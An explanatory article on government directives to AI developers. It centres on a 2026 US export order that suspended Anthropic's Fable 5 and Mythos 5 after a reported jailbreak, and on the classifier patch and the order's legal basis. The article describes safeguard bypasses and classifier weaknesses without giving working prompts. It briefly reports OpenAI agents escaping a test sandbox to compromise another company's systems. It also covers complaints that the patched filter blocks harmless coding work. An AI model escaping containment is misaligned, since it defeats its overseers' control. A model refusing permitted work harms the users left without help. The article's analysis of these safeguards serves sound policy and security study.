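# Government directives to AI developers: mandated patches, audits, pauses, logging and trusted-user review

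## What a government directive to an AI developer is

A government directive to an AI developer is a demand by a public authority that a company do something, or stop doing something, with the AI models it builds. It may be a formal order backed by a fine, a term in a contract, or a request made by telephone. The companies are mostly frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the leaders, and lists Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the other frontier developers.

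Two developments explain why 2026 brought so many directives. In the spring, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, some of them decades old (*Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat*, editorial carried by Bloomberg Government, 2026). Such a model can help defenders fix flaws or help attackers exploit them. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) counts the discovery among the reasons the Trump administration moved away from its hands-off policy. Then in July, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolated environment, reached the open internet and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) treats this episode as a turning point. By the end of September, the US government had issued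 the order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline and had signed a voluntary accord with developers on external audits.

### Weights, hosting and safeguards

The effect of a directive depends on who holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, and users send prompts and receive answers without ever holding the weights. The provider can alter the model, filter what goes in and out, record the exchanges and close accounts, and the change reaches every user. If a developer has published the weights, a government can still order it to stop distributing them, but the copies other people hold will keep working.

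Even an order to one company to delete its own model is hard to check. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo app, to delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. Perez notes that an outsider cannot readily confirm that a company has deleted its weights, and the Commission had to rely on the firm's sworn statement.

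Developers train their models to refuse certain requests and add further safeguards. A jailbreak is a way to get a model to do what those safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of requests. The newsletter Transformer reported in *Government control of AI has begun* that the research group FAR.AI had found three jailbreaks that made DeepSeek's V4-Pro comply with nearly all harmful requests. One had already circulated on social media after DeepSeek released its previous model.

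A safety classifier is a filter, separate from the model, that detects and blocks certain requests or answers. Anthropic, for example, put classifiers in front of Fable 5 to divert requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Because the classifier is separate, the developer can retrain it without changing the model's weights, which makes it an obvious place to start when an authority wants a particular jailbreak closed.

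### What governments ask for

Governments have made five main demands, and for a company that runs a hosted model they come to this:

- A mandated patch requires the company to change the model or its safeguards before it may offer the model, or offer it again.
- An external audit requires it to let a body from outside examine its models or its internal controls.
- A pause requires it to cut off access to a model, or to hold back a release, for some users or for all.
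- A logging demand requires it to keep records of what users asked and what the model did, and sometimes to hand them over.
- A demand for user review requires it to check who its customers are and to refuse those whom the government has not accepted, often by means of an approved-user list.

An authority can combine several of these demands, as regulators of other machines have done for years. In March 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered a pause by grounding the Boeing 737 MAX. The order took effect at once, allowed only aircraft already in the air to finish their flights, and set no date for their return. The agency later required a software patch and other corrective work, which operators had to complete on each plane before it could fly again.

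A patch does not always require a pause. In December 2023 the US road-safety regulator recalled about two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature, and the fix was a software update sent over the air while the cars stayed on the road. A hosted model is closer to the Tesla than to the Boeing, since its provider can often repair it while people are using it. Whether an authority will accept a repair in service depends on how dangerous the authority thinks the model is until it is fixed.

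The aviation order came with an established process for returning to service, which AI law mostly lacks. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, including companies' own policies. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specified when operation may resume. A developer that pauses a model under such rules may therefore have to negotiate the terms for restarting it.

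### Orders, conditions and requests

The same demand can carry very different force. A binding order rests on a stated legal power and carries a penalty for disobedience. The American safety statutes that Perez collects show how much these powers vary in strength. Workplace inspectors have no power to shut a plant themselves, even when workers are in imminent danger, so the Secretary of Labor has to seek an order from a federal court. The environmental regulator can issue its own order, lasting up to sixty days, when a lawsuit is impracticable. The aviation regulator can ground a whole fleet without going to court first.

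An authority can also attach a demand to something the company wants, such as a licence or a contract, which the company forgoes if it refuses. Approval regulation is the strictest arrangement of this sort. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that it requires the government to clear a product before anyone may develop, produce or market it, and that the usual models are the American regimes for drugs, aircraft and nuclear power. The United States has no such regime for AI. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 on frontier models set up a voluntary review and disclaimed any power to require a licence.

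Government contracts can impose some of the same requirements as a licence. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, describes two ways an agency might use a nominally voluntary safety review when it buys AI. It can refuse to consider vendors that have not gone through the review, or it can give credit for the review when it scores bids. She thinks the second is often more powerful at first, because suppliers adapt before anyone has announced a rule, and that the review may later become a minimum requirement. The Department of Energy's 2026 clause on "unbiased AI" also extends to subcontractors at all tiers, so a developer that has never signed a federal contract can become subject to the government's terms through a customer that has.

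An informal demand has no stated legal power or penalty and works through pressure. The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House asked Anthropic in spring 2026 not to widen access to Mythos. Shakeel Hashim, discussing the report in the newsletter Transformer, wrote that the White House had no specific authority to block a model's deployment. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, at the risk of worsening relations that were already poor. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime."

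Hashim objected to the lack of any law or threshold behind the request, but not to government involvement itself. He thought that private companies should not decide alone how to deploy capabilities of this kind. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) also worry that a government that settles access case by case will have no orderly process ready when a serious AI-driven attack comes, and that whatever it improvises under that pressure is likely to overreach.

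When the government is also a large customer, a developer can find it hard to tell a request from a condition of keeping its contracts, even if no official mentions them. A presidential memorandum of early June 2026 directed defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with firms whose conduct shows a pattern at odds with its AI policies. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the memorandum as part of a shift towards ad hoc control. *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, likewise describes oversight moving through existing legal powers and informal coordination, with little legislation written for AI.

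### Four questions to put to any directive

The word "directive" in a letter or headline can refer to any of these. To tell which one a company has received, it helps to ask who issued it, under what power, with what penalty, and who can review it.

The issuer matters because legal powers belong to particular offices. A trade ministry can license exports, while a presidential adviser may have no authority to order a company to do anything. The power itself matters because a statute will often specify what must have happened before an official may act, what the official may demand, and for how long. A fine is the most visible penalty, but a company can also lose a licence, a contract or an official's goodwill, so a developer that complies with an informal demand may be trying to avoid an unwritten penalty.

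Agencies' stop orders generally take effect before courts review them, as Perez points out, so a company may have to obey before any outsider has looked at the evidence. Even if the company wins in court, the agency may issue a similar order. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A federal judge blocked the order, faulting the department for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another to the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed him because his injunction had covered only the first order. Meanwhile, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

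An informal demand may leave a judge with no formal decision to examine. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure and access to the courts whenever the government attempts to restrict a model, and possibly a way for Congress to override the attempt.

### A worked example: CISA's emergency directives

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has issued emergency directives since 2019, most of them about software flaws. They show how much the four questions can reveal about a directive. On 25 September 2025, in *ED 25-03*, CISA ordered federal agencies to address flaws that attackers were already exploiting in Cisco security devices. Agencies had to find every affected device. For hardware that faced the public internet, they had until the end of the next day to send CISA a copy of the device's memory for analysis. If the analysis showed a break-in,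 they had to disconnect the device immediately but leave it switched on. Otherwise they had to install Cisco's updates, or retire the device if Cisco's support for it was about to end. Every agency also had to send CISA a full inventory by 2 October.

CISA's director issued the order under a power that Congress gave to the Secretary of Homeland Security and then delegated to CISA. Section 3553 of title 44 of the U.S. Code, *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary*, sets the terms of that power. The Secretary may act on a "known or reasonably suspected" threat if it is a substantial threat to an agency's information security. The order must state its reasons and duration, use the least intrusive means possible and last for the shortest practicable time. The power does not cover military and intelligence systems.

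Agencies are legally required to comply, but section 3553 sets no fine for failing to do so. The Director of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, oversees compliance and can use existing powers to hold an agency to account. Review also stays inside government, and private companies have no appeal under the section. CISA must notify the budget director and the affected agencies immediately, and congressional committees receive a yearly report.

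It also gives CISA no power to command a private company, because an emergency directive may go only to "the head of an agency". CISA could use this power to make agencies install Cisco's updates, but not to make Cisco write them or a bank install them. CISA (2025) could only "strongly urge" everyone outside the federal government to take the same steps.

Emergency directives also affect private companies, because the power covers systems that others operate on an agency's behalf, including some run by commercial cloud providers. On 25 February 2026 CISA issued another emergency directive, ED 26-03, on a different line of Cisco products. Agencies had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to install the updates, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Calls on Agencies to Secure Cisco SD-WAN Systems* (2026). On the evening of 25 February, FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services for government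 use, emailed every provider in its marketplace. The email, *Emergency Directive 26-03 Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco-SD WAN Systems* (2026), set the same deadline for providers, required a report even from those with no affected equipment, and warned that deficiencies might lead to corrective action.

The demand to patch was thus a binding order for federal departments, a condition for cloud companies that wanted to stay in the federal market, and advice for water utilities. WaterISAC's *CISA Sends Emergency Directive to Mitigate Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) told utilities that only federal civilian agencies had to comply, but urged them to follow the directive anyway.

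A developer that sells a hosted model to federal agencies is in much the same position as those cloud providers. CISA could not use an emergency directive to make the developer repair the model for the public, but it could tell agencies to stop using the model until the developer had repaired it. CISA's standing directives, called binding operational directives, have the same limit. Its June 2026 directive on security updates does not apply directly to contractors unless their contract provides for it, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. CISA told agencies to review their contracts and identify which ones needed changing.

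## The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to let any foreign national use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening, and the public could not use Fable 5 again until 1 July. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the US government had never before used export controls to cut off a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

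### From release to shutdown

Anthropic had released the models three days earlier, on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. In the month before launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had also told the government the release date several times, and the government had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

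Anthropic's relations with security officials were already strained. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), citing The Washington Post, reports that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos and that Anthropic then added about fifty more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, so the officials who heard about a jailbreak were already considering that step.

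Within two days of the launch, Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

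Two people familiar with Amazon gave Herrera and Nolan that version. Cai and Haslett (2026) report in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* that another said Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning.

Amazon, which tested Fable 5, had conflicting financial interests in it. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023. It supplies much of Anthropic's cloud computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), and resells Anthropic's models. It also has its own AI products and stakes in rival developers, as TweakTown's *Anthropic's own $13 billion investor helped get the White House to ban* notes. Amazon might gain as a competitor from the removal of Fable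 5, but it stood to lose as an investor and supplier, especially with Anthropic preparing to sell shares to the public. Its motive is therefore hard to infer from its interests, and it has declined to discuss its conversations with officials.

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic got. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to pull Fable 5. A person close to Anthropic told Cai and Haslett that officials first asked for the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at around noon and reached him by phone within 75 minutes. Axios's source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat it did not describe.

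Amodei then spoke three times with a group of officials that included Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. He argued that the bypass was specific and left most of the safeguards intact. The officials had already consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings, and he did not persuade them.

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It was an "is-informed" letter, a notice that one company now needs a licence for a given export. Lutnick cited export-control law and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lawyers dispute how far that law applies to a hosted model. He gave no reason for the restriction, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement would last "until further notice".

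### Why a bar on foreign nationals became a shutdown for everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing the models to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. It did not mention American users. US export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The requirement therefore covered a French engineer in San Francisco as well as a user in Paris, and it also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

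The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. If it had kept serving Americans, it would have risked an offence each time it served a foreigner by mistake. By about 10 p.m. it had closed both models to everyone, while its other models stayed available. Closing the two models to everyone was also one of the outcomes officials had asked for by phone that afternoon.

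The shutdown affected defenders as well as the public, since Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 too. Politicians abroad took it as a warning about depending on American companies. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that if others control your infrastructure, they can unplug it.

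### How serious was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, gave the administration's fullest public defence in a 13 June post, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in his newsletter, thezvi. Sacks wrote that Fable is Mythos with guardrails, and that if the guardrails fail, people who should not have Mythos's hacking abilities can reach them. He said a trusted partner had found such a failure, and that the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, but he refused. According to Sacks, the government imposed the controls reluctantly, and only after that refusal, and wanted to lift them as soon as Anthropic had dealt with the problem.

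This argument holds even if Amazon's researchers extracted nothing terrible. A hole in Fable 5's safeguards might give access to the strongest hacking model then available, while a hole in a weaker model's safeguards exposes only that model. An administration official told Axios that other models did not worry the government because they were less capable than Mythos. Officials also had some reason to doubt Fable 5's safeguards. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with the model within hours and extended it to longer automated tasks within days. Anthropic disclosed this in the document it published with the model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

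Anthropic had said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous for general release and had asked for regulation. Sacks argued that it could therefore hardly call a bypass of its own product's safeguards minor. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would never have acted if the company had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the finding showed very little. It said the technique had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. The company doubted that any developer could make a model immune to narrow jailbreaks. It argued that if one were enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, no frontier developer could release a new model.

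By 30 June Anthropic had tested the claim that other models could do the same. It found that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its small model Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration.

Anthropic also said it did not regard the bypass as a step towards Mythos. It had set Fable 5's filters to refuse many requests that were probably harmless, so that a dangerous request would have to get well past the point where refusals begin. Anthropic calls this buffer a safety margin, and it believed Amazon's researchers had got into the margin but not past it.

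Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request and believed she was the only outside expert who had. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the tests used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws the researchers had planted. The result, after several manual steps, was a set of scripts for testing patches. She considered this ordinary defensive work. Her account calls for some caution because Anthropic chose her as a reader, but she also sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. More than eighty cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, although she said her colleagues had not yet read the paper when they signed.

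Some accounts of the jailbreak were much more alarming. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the workaround gave access to the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Experts cited by CyberScoop replied that the research did not show anyone reaching such capabilities. The news site Semafor reported that people in government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but it could not establish the basis for that suspicion. Anthropic said that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak.

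Anthropic's account of what Amazon's researchers obtained is better supported than the government's. Anthropic named the models it had compared, and an outside reader of the paper agreed with it, while the government published no evidence. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that this was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing body, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that no such review had been needed.

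Sacks's account of Anthropic's response that Friday is better supported. The company did not immediately fix the bypass or take the model down, and its later repair suggests that it could have fixed this one technique. Whether it refused a reasonable request depends on what officials asked for. Mowshowitz noted that Sacks's post could describe a demand to close one particular jailbreak, which he thought Anthropic could meet within days, or a demand that no similar jailbreak ever work again, which nobody could meet. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts in which officials insisted on guardrails that users could not bypass at all. No written version of the request has become public, and Lutnick's letter did not specify a repair.

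### The patch

Talks began that weekend, when senior technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington. By Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. Later in the month, co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other officials while Amodei took a hands-off role, which reduced the friction, according to Bloomberg's sources in a report carried by Fortune (2026). On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models.

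Anthropic's fix was an improved safety classifier, which it trained with the government to recognise and block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

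Before the order, Anthropic had angered AI researchers by hiding some of the times Fable 5's safeguards were active, and it apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported on 11 June.

CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both the old set and the new were "extraordinarily strong". This is the only official verdict on the patch, and outsiders cannot easily check it. Shortly before the order, administration officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The verdict is also hard to reconcile with the government's case, since CAISI's tests do not explain why the model had to come off the market if the old safeguards were already that strong.

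Anthropic acknowledged that the patch's new classifier would block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and promised to refine it. Users had complained that the model was too restrictive even at its first release, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objected that defenders do routine coding and debugging all day. She wrote that those who most need help will mostly never qualify for Mythos, and now get a weaker model whenever they trigger the classifier.

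A legal columnist for the law firm Steptoe also found Fable 5 "even touchier" after its return, but his example was a set of questions about pharmaceutical patents, which a cybersecurity filter would have little reason to block. The scale of the problem is hard to judge from such reports because Anthropic announced a block rate for the jailbreak but not for harmless requests.

### What a 99% block rate proves

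The figure of over 99% means that people who repeat the one technique Amazon's researchers used will nearly always fail. It does not measure how well Fable 5 resists a technique that nobody had reported when Anthropic trained the classifier. In its announcement, Anthropic did not say how many attempts the figure was based on or how widely it had varied them.

Even for the reported technique, a small failure rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried a hundred times would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic has other defences against repetition. It trains the model to refuse, and it keeps customer data for thirty days to look for patterns of misuse. But these defences existed before the patch, so the block rate doesn't measure how well they work.

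The deeper difficulty is that classifiers learn only an approximate boundary between requests to block and requests to allow. Developers train them on examples of both, and more and better examples make the boundary more accurate. CNAS explains that because no classifier generalises perfectly, some harmful requests will always fall on the permitted side, and attackers can search for them. A patch of this kind adds examples around one known gap. It may also close neighbouring gaps, but someone has to test for that separately.

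Broader tests have had mixed results. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that testers had found no universal jailbreak against one of its defensive methods in more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, although they did find narrower ones. In April, testers at the UK's AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. Good defences can evidently make universal jailbreaks rare and hard to find, but a developer cannot promise that none will appear.

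When Anthropic announced the patch, it wrote that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible" and that it expected people to find more in Fable 5. It set up a team to watch for reports around the clock and invited outside researchers to submit what they found. So when the government lifted the controls, it accepted a model that somebody would jailbreak again. If officials had wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, they had dropped that demand by the end of June.

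### The terms of the return

Lutnick withdrew the controls in a letter on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The word "approve" seemed inconsistent with the president's executive order from four weeks earlier, which had kept review voluntary.

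Reuters saw the letter, and Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists the three commitments that Lutnick recorded in it. Anthropic agreed:

- to look for security risks itself and deal with them;
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

Anthropic gave more detail in its own announcement. It promised designated agencies early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with company staff to help with testing. It said it would quickly notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it built in response. It also offered staff and computing power for joint research, and said it would work towards a voluntary industry standard.

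Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments, or "should circumstances change". *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that he set no criteria for using this power and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The detailed terms of the commitments remain undisclosed. Customers who had built products on Fable 5 got no protection against another shutdown.

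Anthropic has tried to supply the missing criteria with a draft 0-to-4 scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it is working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. A jailbreak scores higher the further it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, the more kinds of attack it works for, the less effort it takes to use and the easier it is to find. Anthropic explained after the relaunch that a jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do scores 0, whatever its other features.

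Based on the company's own test results, Amazon's finding would probably score zero on the scale. Sacks could object that such a scale measures what a jailbreak has already released, while he was worried about what the next one might release from a model as strong as Mythos. CNAS proposed a similar scale in June, but wanted CAISI and the NSA to reproduce and judge each reported jailbreak themselves instead of relying on the developer's judgment. Lutnick's letter does not commit the Commerce Department to either scale, and he could reimpose the controls over a jailbreak that Anthropic rates as harmless.

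## Whether export law allowed the June 2026 order

Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the licence requirement, so it still matters whether he had the power to impose it in June. That depends largely on whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends a prompt to a hosted model and reads the reply, which no court has decided. Commerce can probably control who receives a model's weights, and it can arguably control some of a model's answers. The June order depended on a much weaker claim, that Commerce can control all foreign use.

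### The statute and the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main American statute on exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Unlike earlier export statutes, it has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations list controlled items, but BIS can also require a licence for an unlisted item because of who might use it or for what purpose.

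An is-informed letter lets BIS immediately impose such a requirement on one company, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a new rule. BIS has sent these letters fairly regularly to keep chips and chip-making equipment from particular buyers in China, and a public rule has often followed, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains. The letter to Anthropic was also an is-informed letter, but it covered every foreign national in the world.

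Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports of any item under the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave the finding of unacceptable risk some factual basis. But it found no precedent for using the provision to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever the country or use.

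Commerce could answer that a Chinese intelligence service might gain access to the model through a customer in Canada or Japan. Lutnick did not argue this in the letter or say which military-intelligence use he had in mind.

Lutnick's other authority was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It expressly allows interim controls, such as a notice that an export needs a licence. But in the text on FindLaw, the Secretary's power covers technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and the process in subsection (a) includes a notice and comment period. Lutnick could argue that interim controls are of little use if they must wait for a slow public process, but the wording still seems to require that somebody identify the technology first.

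On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had gone through the interagency and public process before it acted and, if not, why it thought it could skip that process. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), contained twelve questions, with answers requested by 26 June. In July, Commerce's Jeffrey Kessler gave a partial answer when he testified that no other department had reviewed the order. It therefore seems unlikely that an interagency process identified these two models.

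The two provisions are separate, so Commerce could lose the argument about § 4817 and still rely on § 744.22. But under either one, it can require a licence only for an export, a re-export or a transfer within a country.

### The weights

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that export regulations have long covered software, source code and the electronic transmission of technical data, and that the encryption disputes of the 1990s settled that governments can control code. The argument by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints is therefore too strong as an account of the law. Hoefer thinks the rules are difficult to apply to a hosted model because they assume one party hands an identifiable item to another.

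A model's weights are an item of that kind. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them the cleanest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had put certain weights on the control list under classification 4E091. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, so no classification for weights was in effect when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. He did not strictly need one, because § 744.22 also covers unlisted items.

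But a control on the weights would not have kept the public from using Fable 5, because users never receive the weights of a hosted model. The control would have stopped Anthropic from sending a copy of the weights abroad and kept some of its foreign employees from doing their work. Rozenshtein warned that those employees might include the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

Lutnick's letter named the models themselves and did not limit the requirement to their weights. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated an AI model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology, though the regulations' definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996.

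### The answers

The 2018 Act defines technology as information necessary for the "development, production or use" of a commodity, of software or of other technology. Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answer could count as controlled technology if, for example, a user abroad gets Mythos 5 to write working code for a cyberattack and the regulations cover software of that kind. The user would have received the answer, so there would clearly have been a transfer.

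This theory comes closest to what worried officials, but it supports a much narrower order than the one Lutnick issued. Most requests to a general-purpose model, such as summarizing a contract, have nothing to do with any controlled item. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that Lutnick did not mention individual answers or say which controlled items they might help someone make. The answers he might have feared also had not yet been generated when he signed the letter.

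To justify banning all foreign use because of a few dangerous answers, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers. Rozenshtein calls this a preventive justification, and it depends on the disputed facts of the jailbreak. Anthropic reported that CAISI later praised the old safeguards, which would make the justification harder to defend.

### Access to the running model

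The order therefore needed a third theory, that using the model is itself an export. For foreigners inside the United States, the relevant rule is the deemed export rule, 15 C.F.R. § 734.13(b), which applies to the "release" of technology or source code.

BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the technology. Seeing an item briefly is not necessarily enough, and neither is the mere possibility of access. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends text over the internet and gets text back, without seeing the weights, the architecture or the source code. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that calling this a release would be "a considerable stretch".

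The rules for ordinary software support the same conclusion. The regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run and people mostly cannot read, from deemed exports. An American company can therefore give object code to a foreign colleague in Texas without making a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer could work back from it to something like the readable source code that programmers write. A user of Fable 5 receives less than that colleague, because no part of the program reaches the user's computer.

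BIS had also advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau treated software the same way. A company could let people abroad use a program running on an American server without exporting anything, as long as they could not download it and did not receive code, a licence key or controlled technology. Mayer Brown notes that companies relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website after the June order.

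The last of those conditions allows for the theory about answers, because a cloud provider that sends controlled technology to a customer abroad has exported that technology, though this doesn't make the rest of the service an export.

Many members of Congress seem to have thought that existing law did not cover remote access. On 12 January 2026, five months before the order, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026). The bill would amend the 2018 Act so that BIS could license remote access and penalise violations. In the text reproduced by Bill Sponsor's *Remote Access Security Act*, the bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location than the item's. BIS could act where that use might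 pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act were thinking mainly of Chinese companies that rent advanced American chips in data centres. But its sponsor, Lawler (2026), described the gap in general terms in *Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House*, saying that as the rules stand, "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still pending on 30 June, according to Mayer Brown.

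The 2026 vote counts against Commerce but is not conclusive. A vote in one chamber cannot show what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. The stronger evidence against the department is that BIS had told companies for seventeen years that remote use was not an export.

### Commerce's best reply

Commerce could argue that a hosted model differs from the services it considered in 2009, because people can copy a model's abilities by questioning it. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories did this to its models. If a foreign laboratory can copy much of what makes a model valuable by collecting enough answers, it may not need the weights.

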